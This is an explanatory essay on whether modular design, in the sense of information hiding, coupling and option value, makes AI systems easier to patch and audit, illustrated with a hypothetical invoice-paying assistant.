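# Whether modular design makes AI systems easier to patch and audit

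## What does it mean for an AI system to be modular?

Modularity is the degree to which people can separate a system's parts and change or replace one without altering the others. A desktop computer is quite modular, since its owner can swap the keyboard without touching the processor. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is much less so. Its developers train billions of numbers together without assigning some to French grammar and others to arithmetic.

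Some researchers propose building AI systems from separable components so that an engineer can find, correct and recheck a fault in one place. They hope this will make systems easier to patch and to audit, though a design can help with one and not the other. A patch is a targeted change meant to correct one fault without altering other behaviour. An audit is an examination that gives someone other than the builder grounds to believe a stated claim about a system.

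An AI assistant that pays a company's suppliers could be built from three pieces: a reader that turns each incoming document into a record (supplier, amount, account number, due date), a planner that uses the records to decide which bills to pay and when and writes the payment orders, and a payer that sends the orders to the bank. Its builders could instead train one network to turn the page directly into a payment order. Suppose either version reads the German amount "1.250", which means one thousand two hundred and fifty, as one and a quarter. Fixing that fault, and convincing an outsider that it is fixed, would take very different work in the two versions.

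### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. An input goes in as numbers that stand for pixels or for fragments of text (tokens). Layer after layer multiplies these numbers by weights and transforms the results, and the last layer yields the output. Programmers choose the arrangement of layers, the architecture, but they do not choose the weights. As Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, describes the usual practice, the weights start out random and an automatic procedure, gradient descent, then adjusts them. For each weight *w* the procedure computes how the error *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

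*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step over a vast number of examples.

Fine-tuning continues the same process from a network that developers have already trained, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It can change behaviour a good deal. According to *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, without fine-tuning the output of the early GPT models could get stuck in repetition or trail off into trivial completions. Faults are awkward to repair this way because a network contains no line of code for reading a full stop inside a number. Its treatment of "1.250" depends on many weights, and fine-tuning on German invoices changes all of them, even though they also affect other behaviour.

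### Modules, interfaces and coupling

The terms for separable parts come from software engineering, where a module is a part of a system that engineers can change or replace while the other parts rely only on its interface. The interface is what one module may receive from another and assume about it. The interface between the reader and the planner is the four-field record. If the planner depends only on that record, the company can replace the reader with a better program, or with a clerk, without changing the planner. Two theories explain when such a division is worthwhile: information hiding, which concerns what each module should hide, and the economics of design rules, which are the decisions that all modules must follow.

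*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) gave the field a measure of how poorly a system is divided into modules, called coupling. Coupling is the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. It increases with the complexity of the connection, when one module refers to something inside another rather than to the module as a whole, and when a module passes instructions as well as data. A planner that receives the four-field record is weakly coupled to the reader. A planner that consults the reader's internal scores, or runs whichever routine a flag from the reader specifies, is strongly coupled to it, so a change to the reader may break the planner. The paper describes "ripple" effects, in which a correction in one place causes an error in another, which needs its own correction, and so on.

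They considered shared storage the worst case because it connects every module that uses it to every other, even when the modules have no other reason to interact. They counted *N* · *M* · (*M* − 1) paths along which a change or an error can spread when *M* modules share *N* items, so three modules that share 25 variables have 150 paths. Many assistants built on language models share storage in this way, through a running transcript that every component reads and extends.

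Stevens and colleagues also warned that splitting an existing program into modules is difficult because its parts usually already overlap too much. But their account concerned program statements, which a programmer can read and edit. Programmers cannot read and edit a trained network's weights in the same way, so the account needs testing on trained networks before anyone applies it to them.

### Three levels at which a system can divide

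People who argue about modular AI often mean different things by "module". A module may be a model or program within a larger system, a region of a single neural network, or one of several services run by different organisations.

At the system level, developers connect several models and programs. Schiestle and Imbrie define a compound AI system as a set of distinct components, including at least one AI model, in which the steps outside the models, such as combining or reformatting data, were not learned in training. Their example is a car that must detect objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Engineers can do this by training a network for each sensor and combining the predictions, which makes a compound system, or by training one network on all the signals together, which makes a single model. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write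 a compound system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the language models, *C* is the other components, and *D* is the design that connects them. In their view, fine-tuning a model does not by itself produce a compound system, because it refines the model without adding other components.

Schiestle and Imbrie, however, count even a single model behind a prompt template, a fixed text that rewords the user's question, as a compound system. An engineer therefore learns little from the label about whether the parts can be usefully separated, and more from a diagram. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) treats the simplest compound systems as graphs in which each node is a module, each arrow carries one module's output to the next, and the arrows never form a loop. The payment assistant fits this description if documents flow from reader to planner to payer, but not if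 the planner can send a document back to the reader with a question. Such loops are common, and Chen and colleagues include one in their model pipeline. With the loop in place, a change to the planner also changes what the reader has to handle.

At the network level, modularity means divisions inside a single trained network. A monolithic model has no such divisions, because its developers train the weights together and enforce no internal boundary. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes large language models as typically monolithic in use as well, since developers pretrain, fine-tune and serve each one as a single unit. Some researchers try to confine a kind of knowledge or skill to a chosen region of the weights so that they can later remove it or work on it alone.

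At the service level, the parts belong to different teams or firms. The company might rent its reader from one vendor and its planner from another, and rely on the bank for the payer. Common protocols make these parts easier to combine. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent handles messages between agents. Contracts and access rights partly define the boundaries between parts at this level. The vendor may retrain the reader without telling anyone, and the company may have no right to inspect it.

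A system can be modular at one of these levels and monolithic at another. The rented reader is a replaceable part of the assistant, but it is probably a single undivided network inside. Evidence that companies can switch vendors in a week is therefore irrelevant to whether anyone can remove a piece of knowledge from a network's weights.

### End-to-end training

In end-to-end training, the error signal from the final output adjusts every learned part of the system. People often treat "end-to-end" as the opposite of "modular", which causes a lot of confusion. The first term describes how the weights are learned and the second describes how the parts fit together, so the two can vary independently.

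For the error signal to reach a part, every step between that part and the output must be differentiable, meaning that the effect of a small change can be computed and passed back. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that ordinary program code and calls to outside tools usually block the signal, so developers of compound systems need other methods of tuning them. If the builders of the payment assistant made all its steps differentiable, they could keep the reader and the planner as separate blocks and train both on whether the right payment went out.

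Driving research has done much the same. UniAD, a driving system from 2023, has perception and prediction modules inside a single network, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes the learned "task queries" that connect them. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues accordingly call a system end-to-end when its parts are optimised together for the final driving behaviour, however much structure it has. They also describe a system that looks modular on paper but in which errors from the last stage reshape the first. In the payment assistant, a reader trained this way might learn to enter a false due date because that leads the planner to pay the right bills. The record would still have its four fields, but the one labelled as the due date would no longer reliably contain it.

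Glasmachers pointed out that nothing forces a module to learn the role its designer intended. When modules are trained end to end, the correction to a weight in one module also depends on the weights of later modules, because the error signal passes back through them. He showed how strong this dependence can be with a chain of tiny networks, each with 94 weights, that only had to copy one of ten symbols from input to output. One network learned the task easily. Each additional network multiplied the training effort roughly tenfold, and with five, eight out of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. Developers now routinely train far deeper networks end to end, so the experiment is poor evidence that the method breaks down with size, but it is better evidence that modules which look separate on a diagram can depend heavily on one another during training.

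Mixture-of-experts networks cause a similar confusion. Many of their layers contain a set of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that directs each token to a few of them. After OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Schiestle and Imbrie decide such cases by the gating, their word for the router's job. They count the network as one model if the router and the experts learn in the same training run and the answer comes from a single pass through the network, even though most of it is inactive for any given token. If developers train eight models separately and add an independent gate to choose among them, Schiestle and Imbrie call the result a compound system.

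The experts in a standard network of this kind also make poor modules. For each expert, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 features (recognisable patterns in the network's activity) that best predicted when the router would pick it, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert handled a single subject, its features would form one group. Instead, they formed about 11 groups on average in each of the two models studied, compared with roughly 17 for a random set of features, so each expert's features were only loosely related. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the later layers mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in mathematical typesetting, whatever the subject of the text.

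A standard network also loses accuracy when most of its experts are removed. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with an eighth it fell by 15. They then trained a second network, EMO, with the added rule that all tokens in a document must choose their experts from a shared pool. With the same fractions of experts kept, EMO's accuracy fell by only 1 and 3 points. Both networks were trained end to end in a single run, and the full models performed about equally well, though EMO trailed by a point or two on several tests. Training can evidently produce groups of experts that work alone, but the accuracy scores for those groups do not show whether an engineer could correct a fault in one without disturbing the others.

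### What "easier to patch" requires

A claim that some design is easier to patch covers at least four things, and a design may manage some and fail others.

The first is *location*, or whether an engineer can find the part at fault. In the three-piece assistant, the engineer opens the record. If the amount field holds 1.25, the reader made the mistake; if it holds 1,250 and the order says 1.25, the planner did. The single network leaves no such record. Guan and colleagues make the same point about driving, where a failure in a unified model can be harder to debug than one in a modular system. Even with separate parts, the engineer may not find one at fault. If nobody agreed on a number format for the amount field, both modules may be working as designed, and the fault is in the interface between them.

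*Containment* means that the change stays local. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, defines modularity similarly. Its 2023 definition, in arc42's reproduction, is about limiting changes to one component from affecting others. Suppose someone noticed the tiny German amounts a year ago and told the planner to multiply them by a thousand. If an engineer now repairs the reader and the old rule applies to every German invoice, the planner turns a correct 1,250 into 1,250,000.

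*Revalidation* is the testing that people must repeat after a change before they can trust the system again. It differs from containment because a change may stay local without anyone being able to tell that it did. If the company can rely on the interface, it retests the reader and runs a few payments through the whole system. Otherwise, it has to test everything, and loses much of the saving from a small repair.

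*Durability* is whether the fix lasts. Later fine-tuning for another purpose can change the weights that carried the correction, a vendor can replace the model behind the reader, or an invoice with a slightly different layout can bring the old mistake back. *Maintainability*, a summary of an earlier version of the ISO standard, lists modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability but not durability, perhaps because ordinary code stays the same until someone edits it.

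### What "easier to audit" requires

Auditing a system requires different things from patching it. The company may be able to replace a rented reader in an afternoon, but its auditor still learns nothing about how the reader works. A single network that outputs the amount it has read before it issues the payment order gives the auditor something to inspect, although that amount may not be the one that determined the payment, and correcting an error still means retraining the whole network.

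An auditor first needs *observability*, which Stevens and colleagues described as the ability to perceive easily how and why actions occur. A log of every record that passes from reader to planner shows much of how the system's actions occur, but the reasons for them may remain hidden inside each model.

*Checkability* means that someone can test a claim about a part. Its near equivalent in *Maintainability* is testability, the ease with which people can set criteria for a component and check whether it meets them. The claim "The reader copies the account number correctly from 999 invoices in 1,000" is easy to test. "The planner acts in the company's interest" is not testable until someone specifies what would count against it, and dividing the system into parts doesn't make the claim more precise.

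The most demanding requirement is *composition*, which means that claims about the parts must together support a claim about the whole. If the reader is right 99 per cent of the time, and the planner is right 99 per cent of the time when it receives a correct record, about 98 per cent of payments should come out right. But the auditor probably measured the planner on tidy test records, and the planner may handle the reader's real output less well. *Optimas* (2025), a study of how to tune compound systems, notes that individually well-optimised components may still work poorly together, because the upstream component has no information about which inputs suit the downstream one.

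Some claims about a whole system depend on only one module. If an auditor confirms that a bill-paying assistant's payment module rejects every account missing from an approved list, and that the assistant has no other route to the bank, the auditor can conclude that the assistant pays only approved accounts. Checking any single module isn't enough to show that the assistant pays only bills the company really owes. The assistant will still pay an inflated bill from an approved supplier if the reading module copies the bill accurately, the planning module follows its instructions and the payment module enforces the list.

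## Why does information hiding make software easier to change?

Splitting the payment assistant into a reader, a planner and a payer follows the order in which the work happens. The software engineer David Parnas argued that dividing a program this way is usually a mistake, though most people would do it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he divided one small program in two ways and worked out how far each of five likely changes would spread. The better division followed a principle he called information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision that is likely to change.

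Parnas (2002) recalled in *The Secret History of Information Hiding* that the idea grew out of a lunch at Philips in the Netherlands thirty years earlier. A colleague who was writing a compiler asked a database programmer what it meant to "open" a file. The programmer drew the layout of a control block, a small table of addresses and status bits, on a napkin, and the compiler team filed the napkin and wrote code to match. Months later the layout changed, but nobody updated the napkin. The two products failed when the teams put them together. Finding the cause took a while, and correcting the compiler took longer. The compiler team had needed some information about files, but Parnas could not say at the time what the teams should have exchanged instead.

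### One program, divided twice

Parnas's example program makes an index in which people can look up a title by any word in it. It takes each line of text, repeatedly moves the first word to the end, and prints the resulting "circular shifts" of all the lines in alphabetical order. The title "Safety of machines" also yields "of machines Safety" and "machines Safety of", so it appears under S, O and M. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas asked his readers to treat it as if it were a large project.

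In the first division each major step is a module:

- *Input* reads the lines into main memory, packs four characters into each machine word (the fixed-size unit in which the computer stores data) and notes where each line starts.
- *Circular Shift* makes a table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the original line and the address of the shift's first character.
- *Alphabetizer* makes a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
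- *Output* prints the index from that table and the stored characters.
- *Master Control* runs the other four in turn.

Each module is small, with a well-defined interface, and small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would choose roughly this design.

The second division adds a module called Line Storage, and the other modules can reach the text only by calling its functions. CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), for instance, returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The Circular Shifter has a similar function, CSCHAR, which works as if every shift were stored in full, whether or not it is. In the Alphabetizer, ALPH must run first, and ITH(*i*) then gives the number of the shift that comes *i*-th in alphabetical order. Input, Output and Master Control have the same roles as before. Most of the module names are the same in both divisions, but in the second each module depends on much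 less information about the others.

Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody would probably want to revise.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, division by steps | Modules affected, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line Storage |
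| Keeping a table of shifts instead of writing them out | Circular Shift, Alphabetizer, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, before output | Alphabetizer, Output | Alphabetizer |

A new input format is equally easy to handle in both divisions. The next two changes concern storage. A large job might not fit in main memory, and a small one might run faster with one character per machine word. In the first division, the modules work directly on the stored characters, so Parnas counted every module as affected. Garlan and Shaw, in *An Introduction to Software Architecture* (1994), say "almost all", which seems fairer, since Master Control only runs the others in order. In the second division, CHAR(3, 2, 1) still returns the first letter of the second word of line 3 wherever Line Storage keeps it, so no other module has to change.

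The fourth change is to write out every shift in full instead of keeping a table of addresses. In the first division, the Alphabetizer and Output read that table, so both must change along with Circular Shift. The fifth change is to spread the sorting over the time it takes to produce the index. In the first division, Output needs a finished list before it starts. The second division hides the timing of the sorting from callers, so ALPH might sort everything at once, or do nothing and leave ITH to search on request.

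### The criterion and the evidence for it

Parnas concluded from the comparison that designers should first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then design each module to hide one of them from the others. He thought it "almost always incorrect" to begin with a flowchart. A decision about how to store text matters at nearly every step of the program, so the module that hides it cannot correspond to a single step. He had also tried the rule on a translator for a small programming notation. The resulting division suited both a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and several kinds of interpreter, which run it as they go. Many routines needed only slight changes between them.

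People expected modular programming to make software easier to change, let teams work independently, and make systems easier to understand. With the first division, teams must design the shared tables together before any of them can get far, and the tables need care because every module's efficiency depends on them. With the second, teams mainly have to agree on function names and the number and type of parameters. Anyone studying the Output module in the first division also has to learn something about the Input, Circular Shift and Alphabetizer modules, because parts of the tables make sense only in light of how those modules work. Parnas believed that the second division avoided this problem, but he called that his subjective judgement. The paper therefore offers the least support for comprehensibility, the benefit an auditor would care about most.

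Parnas did have some evidence from a class he taught. According to his account in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, he split a project into five modules and assigned four students to each, each of whom had to use a different method. That made 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The students did not know which combinations he would test, so they could rely only on the interface descriptions. He picked 25 combinations at random, and they eventually ran. However, in the conference paper that reported the results, Parnas (1972) called the experiment "completely uncontrolled" and wrote that its numbers had no real value. The class showed that people could build interchangeable modules, which was rare at the time, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show how much work information hiding saves.

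### Where the boundaries have to exist

The second division can also run more slowly. Suppose the Alphabetizer compares two shifts that first differ at the sixth letter. It calls CSCHAR twelve times, and if CSCHAR fetches each letter through CHAR, the comparison takes 24 calls. The first division would read the letters directly from memory. Parnas proposed that programmers write separate functions and that a tool copy the functions' instructions into place when it assembled the program, as compilers now do routinely. This copying may remove the boundaries between modules from the finished program, so Parnas wanted engineers to keep the divided version as well, with a mapping between the two.

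The two versions of the index program could use the same algorithms and data layouts, and might even be identical once assembled. Parnas still considered them substantially different systems, because the runnable form is used only to run the program. People use other forms to change, document and understand it, and the two versions would differ in those forms.

A trained neural network's weights are not compiled from source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah explains that engineers write source code for ordinary software and compile it into a runnable binary, whereas developers of neural networks go directly from a training objective to the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he compares a network's weights to a compiled binary that people must reverse engineer.

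Sorting training data into separate folders does not normally produce a boundary in the weights, even if the data and training code count as the source because developers can edit them and train again.

This makes modularity more likely to hurt performance inside a network than in the software Parnas wrote about. Programmers can keep their source code divided into modules and run a fast, undivided program generated from it. A network is edited in the same form in which it runs, so any boundary has to exist in the running network, where it may reduce speed or accuracy. Modularity is easier in systems built from several models, because the code, prompts and record definitions that connect the models are readable text, and engineers can keep boundaries there as they do in ordinary software.

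### Even a careful interface can reveal too much

Parnas found what he classed as a design error in the better of his own designs. The interface of the Circular Shifter hid how the module stored or calculated the shifts, but it specified their order, with all the shifts of line 1 first, then all those of line 2, and so on. The other modules needed to know only that every shift was present, that none appeared twice, and which line each came from. Fixing the order ruled out a version in which the Circular Shifter produces the shifts already in alphabetical order, ALPH does nothing, and ITH(*i*) just returns *i*.

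*The Secret History of Information Hiding*, written decades later, describes another flaw in the example. Every module relied on the data being strings of characters grouped into longer strings, which made sorting slow. The program could have sorted the individual words once, replaced each with a number that preserved the alphabetical order, and then compared numbers. But the interfaces prevented anyone from making that change within one module. The example had been used for teaching all that time, and only one person had noticed the flaw.

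The inventor of information hiding revealed too much twice in a program of six modules, so designers of larger systems will surely do so too. The risk is probably greater with learned components. A programmer who sees that the shifts arrive in a fixed order can decide not to rely on it, but training can make a model depend on any regularity in its input that happens to reduce the error, and that dependence may not be written down anywhere.

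Some information also has to cross module boundaries. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss describe an attempt to rebuild the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft, using information hiding. They wanted to confine all hardware details to the modules that dealt with the hardware, but maintenance crews needed diagnostic reports that contained some of those details. The designers marked the diagnostic modules as restricted because any program that used one might need revision when the hardware changed.

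Information hiding limits what other modules may depend on, but people can still inspect a module's contents. An auditor's log of an AI system can record everything the reader module does, including its internal scores. If the company later feeds those scores to the planner because the log already contains them, however, the reader module becomes harder to replace.

### Changes that hiding does not contain

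Hiding data formats does not make every kind of change easier. Garlan and Shaw compared four designs for the index program, including a pipeline in which each stage passes its output to the next and shares nothing else. They rated the information-hiding design well for changes to the data format, reuse and performance, but poorly for adding functions. To drop index entries that start with "a" or "the", a programmer would have to modify existing modules or add new ones that slow the program down. In the pipeline, the programmer could insert another stage. But the pipeline rated poorly for changes to the data format, because each stage depends on the format of its input.

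This comparison favours AI pipelines more than Parnas's paper would suggest. Many safety measures are additions, such as a filter that checks a model's answer before the user sees it, and a chain of components has an obvious place to add one. Correcting a convention that several components share is harder than adding a filter.

Cai and Sullivan (2004), in *Software Design Spaces*, examined Parnas's two divisions formally. They wrote each as a set of decisions linked by logical constraints, and had a computer work out which decisions could force changes in which others. The first division turned out to be modular in one respect, because once everyone has fixed the function signatures and data formats, the code of each module is independent of the rest. Its weakness is that those fixed formats include the very decisions Parnas expected to change. (An earlier study, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues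 (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, had put an economic value on the two designs and got results consistent with his conclusions.)

Cai and Sullivan found an unexpected link in the second division between how the program stores lines and how it stores shifts. Both depend on the size of the input. Suppose a program with little memory writes out every shift in full, which is fine for small jobs. If the jobs grow and an engineer moves the lines to disk, the written-out shifts no longer fit in memory, and the Circular Shifter has to change as well. Cai and Sullivan thought the dependence was arguably spurious, partly because their method could not express that input size drives the choice of storage and not the reverse. Still, one outside change can require work on two modules that never refer to each other. If a supplier started sending 300-page contracts,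 the payment assistant's reader and planner might both need work, even if the record passed between them is well designed.

Information hiding can also make faults harder to find in a large system. Parnas and colleagues expected the A-7E software to have hundreds of modules, and realised that maintainers who knew little about the inside of most of them would have to search through piles of documents to find the faulty module. They therefore wrote a guide of under 30 pages that arranged the modules in a tree according to what each one hid. They found the guide very useful, but they had not yet produced a running program when they reported this, and they called their conclusions tentative.

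### Which decisions would a safety patch need hidden?

Like the payment assistant, many self-driving systems follow the flowchart approach that Parnas criticised, with perception, prediction and planning as their stages. Such systems avoid the worst feature of his first division if they pass a narrow record between stages instead of sharing all their data. But the record can still expose a decision that is likely to change. If the amount field in the payment assistant's record contains text such as "1.250", the planner and payer both depend on the number format. A module that hid the format would offer a function returning the amount in cents, and a correction to how German invoices are read would change only that module.

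Parnas wrote about ordinary programs, so applying his criterion to safety patches is an inference. The criterion suggests that designers should list the safety decisions they expect to revise and check whether each has its own module. Likely candidates are tool permissions, policy rules and hazardous knowledge.

Information hiding suits tool permissions best. As long as only the payer module can access the bank, an engineer can withdraw a permission by editing that module's list of permitted actions, without changing the planner.

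Information hiding suits some policy rules better than others. The A-7E design included a "behaviour-hiding" module for the programs that would have to change whenever the required behaviour changed. The company could similarly keep a rule such as "a person must approve payments above €10,000" in one module that the other modules use. If developers have instead written the limit into several prompts and fine-tuned the planner on examples that follow it, they have to find every copy to change it, including the one in the planner's weights. A rule against paying fraudulent bills is harder to isolate, because applying it requires judging the bill's content. The module would probably need its own language model, which would bring the usual problems of correcting one.

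Hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, fits information hiding worst because it does not belong to any processing step. Each general-purpose language model in a chain may have learned it separately, so removing it from the planner model could leave it in the reader model. To hide it as Parnas recommended, developers would have to confine it to one component that they could restrict or delete, or to a known region of a network's weights.

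The benefit of information hiding depends on guessing correctly what will need to change. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas admitted that he had sometimes marked facts as likely to change and later found fundamental reasons why they would not. He also warned against treating something as fixed when it may change, and gave the length of a local phone number as an example. Developers of AI systems can reasonably predict that they will revise permissions and spending limits, but they are much less likely to predict a fault that nobody has seen before, such as a model that reads "1.250" as one and a quarter when it means 1,250.

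## When does dividing a design repay its cost?

Parnas's criterion helps designers decide where a boundary should go, but not whether it is worth the work of creating it. Designers have to find out which parts depend on one another, write the interfaces and make everyone keep to them. Baldwin and Clark (2000), in *Design Rules, Volume 1*, offered a way to weigh this work against its benefits. They argued that the computer industry innovated so quickly because it built complex products from smaller subsystems that people could design independently.

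They counted the benefits of modularity as options, meaning rights to do something later without an obligation to do it. If the company can replace the reader in its payment assistant without changing the planner, it will switch when a better reader comes along and otherwise keep the old one. It doesn't have to predict which fault the better reader will correct, so options appeal to people who expect surprises.

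The working paper *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes visible modules, which contain design rules that the makers of other modules must obey, from hidden modules, whose internal decisions do not affect the others. In the payment assistant, the four-field record is a design rule, and the reader's method of recognising digits is hidden. Parnas had asked how far a change would spread. Baldwin and Clark asked how much the freedom to make that change was worth, and Sullivan and colleagues applied their theory to Parnas's index program.

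### IBM's System/360

The theory's main case is System/360, a family of computers that IBM launched in the 1960s. Baldwin (2023), in *Design rules*, writes that IBM decided to make one set of processors, all able to run the same programs, for all its markets. Customers could then buy a bigger machine without rewriting their software. They could also add disk drives, tape drives and printers as modules, according to Baldwin and Henkel, and new firms, many of them started by former IBM employees, soon began selling such devices in competition with IBM.

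The newcomers connected their products through the interfaces IBM had designed for its own. These interfaces were too simple to patent, so IBM could not block their use and could only sue afterwards. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems.

Baldwin and Clark concluded that the new architecture had caused the industry to break up. Baldwin later agreed that it was fair to criticize this inference for relying on a single case and the order of two events. The case is better evidence that outsiders can also use design rules without the designer's invitation. An AI company that publishes an interface for tools makes it equally easy for outsiders to supply a better filter or attach an untested component.

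### Six ways to change a modular design

Baldwin and Clark described six basic changes, which they called operators. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) defines each operator and gives a formula for its value.

| Operator | What designers do | Example in the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divide an interdependent design into modules under design rules | Separate reading from planning |
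| Substituting | Replace a module with another version | Install a reader that understands "1.250" |
| Augmenting | Add a module and leave the design rules alone | Add a check for duplicate invoices |
| Excluding | Launch a minimal system whose rules allow for later modules | Launch without foreign payments |
| Inverting | Move a function that several modules share into one module that they all use | Keep the €10,000 approval limit in one place |
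| Porting | Make a module work in other systems as well | Use the duplicate check in the expenses system |

A patch is usually a substitution. Engineers correct the reader module, test the new version and swap it for the old one. Adding a safeguard is an augmentation if the existing interfaces already provide the data it needs. A check for duplicate bills can use the supplier, amount and due date already in the record. Checking each bill against its purchase order requires an order number, so the designers would first have to add one to the record and change every module that relies on the record.

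Removing a capability corresponds to excluding, except that excluding leaves the part out from the beginning. In Gamba and Fusari's example, an electricity company builds one small nuclear unit and adds more if prices justify them. The company has to design the connections for the later units at the start. An AI developer can similarly hold a capability back until it has passed its tests.

A capability is easy to remove from a running system only if the rest can work without it. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) distinguishes optional components, which users can leave out, from essential ones. The company can delete a foreign-payments module and still pay domestic bills, but the planner is essential, so the company cannot delete it to get rid of hazardous knowledge in the language model inside.

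Inverting and porting reduce the number of places that need a patch, but they have drawbacks. When Gamba and Fusari value an inversion, they subtract the cost of adapting every module that will use the new one and the lost opportunity to improve each of the old copies separately. If the duplicate check serves five systems, any correction or mistake in it affects all five.

### What is the freedom to redesign one module worth?

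Clark and Baldwin call the answer the module's net option value, NOV. It is the expected gain from trying several redesigns and keeping the best, minus the cost of trying them and the cost of disturbing other modules:

NOV = max over *k* of [ σ · √*n* · Q(*k*) − *c*(*n*) · *k* − *Z* ]

- *k* is the number of independent redesigns, or experiments, that the designers try. They choose the *k* that gives the highest result.
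- σ is the module's technical potential, meaning how widely the value of a redesign varies for better or worse.
- *n* is the module's size, counted in design tasks. Together, σ√*n* is the standard deviation of the value of one redesign.
- Q(*k*) is the expected value of the best of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It counts as zero if every draw is negative, because the designers then keep the old module.
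- *c*(*n*) is the cost of one experiment on a module of size *n*.
- *Z* is the visibility cost, the cost of redesigning the other modules that see the change. For a hidden module it is zero.

Q is 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two and 0.89 for three, so each further attempt adds less. Suppose, in thousands of euros, that σ√*n* is 100 for the payment assistant's reader and each attempt costs 25. One attempt is worth 40 − 25 = 15, two are worth 68 − 50 = 18, and three are worth 89 − 75 = 14, so the company should try two. If the new reader also changed the record, and adapting the planner and payer cost 20, the value of two attempts would fall to −2 and the company should keep the existing reader.

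Visible modules should change less often than hidden ones because other modules depend on them. Gamba and Fusari give the example of a personal computer, whose owner can replace the graphics card alone but usually has to replace the motherboard along with the central processor. This matters for safety because a rule that many modules depend on is hard to revise even when everyone agrees it is wrong.

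Clark and Baldwin value a whole system by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. If the result is positive, the division is worth making.

In practice nobody knows σ, because a design for an invoice reader has no past market prices from which to estimate volatility, as a share does. Baldwin reports that practitioners asked about this more than anything else, and that no quick fix had appeared after 15 years of avoiding the problem and hoping for one. People hardly ever used the operators and their formulas in real design work. The theory is more useful for showing whether a cost or benefit favors dividing a design than for calculating whether to divide a particular AI system.

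### Why the gain grows with the square root of the number of modules

Suppose a redesign of an undivided system changes its value by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *S*. The owner can accept or reject the redesign only as a whole, so one attempt is worth Q(1) · *S*, or about 0.40*S*.

Now divide the system into *j* equal modules whose redesigns succeed or fail independently, and keep the total spread the same. Variances of independent amounts add up, so each module has a variance of *S*²/*j* and a standard deviation of *S*/√*j*. One attempt at one module is worth 0.40*S*/√*j*. There are *j* modules, which makes the value of one round of redesign

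*j* · 0.40*S*/√*j* = √*j* · 0.40*S*

With 25 modules, a round of redesigns is worth five times as much as a single redesign of the whole design. The gain comes entirely from keeping the good parts of a mixed result.

Baldwin gives a simpler example with a computer made of four components. Redesigning a component is equally likely to add $20 to the computer's value or take $20 away. If two components get better and two get worse, the owner of an undivided computer gains nothing, while the owner of a modular one keeps only the two improvements and gains $40. Averaged over all 16 possible results, the redesign is worth $15 to the owner of the undivided computer and $40 to the owner of the modular one.

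The advantage can be far larger when designers try several versions of each module. Using a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark estimate that a modular system is worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integral one. The formula gives about that ratio for 25 attempts at each of 25 modules, compared with one attempt at the whole system.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The modules are equal in size, the value of their redesigns follows a bell curve centred on no change, and the system's value is the sum of its modules' values. The results also require that designers can tell which modules improved and lose nothing by discarding the other redesigns. The square-root result also leaves out the cost of splitting, which Gamba and Fusari expect to rise because more modules need more design rules. If *S* is 100, splitting a system in two adds about 17 to the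 value of a round, but going from 24 modules to 25 adds only 4. At some point, the extra design rules cost more than another module adds.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption for AI systems. If all the redesigns succeed or fail together, splitting adds nothing, because there are no mixed results to choose from. This could happen when a company builds its reader, planner and duplicate check on the same language model and the vendor releases a new version. The assumption that the values of separate changes can be added up is doubtful too. Baldwin now questions whether single changes have well-defined values, since one change may be worthless without another. For example, the reader's ability to extract payment discounts has no value until the planner can use them.

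### How many tests does a change need?

The reduction in testing can matter more than the gain from redesign, particularly for patches. Suppose a system has ten modules and engineers have three candidate versions of each. If they can trust the interfaces, they can test each version separately, which takes 10 × 3 = 30 tests. They then assemble the best version of each module and check that the system runs. In effect, they have picked the best of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems without building the others.

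Suppose a system has ten modules and engineers have three versions of each. If they can trust the interfaces, they can test each version separately, which takes half an hour at a minute per test. Otherwise, a version that works well with one set of neighbours may fail with another, and in the worst case the engineers have to test all 59,049 possible systems, which takes 41 days.

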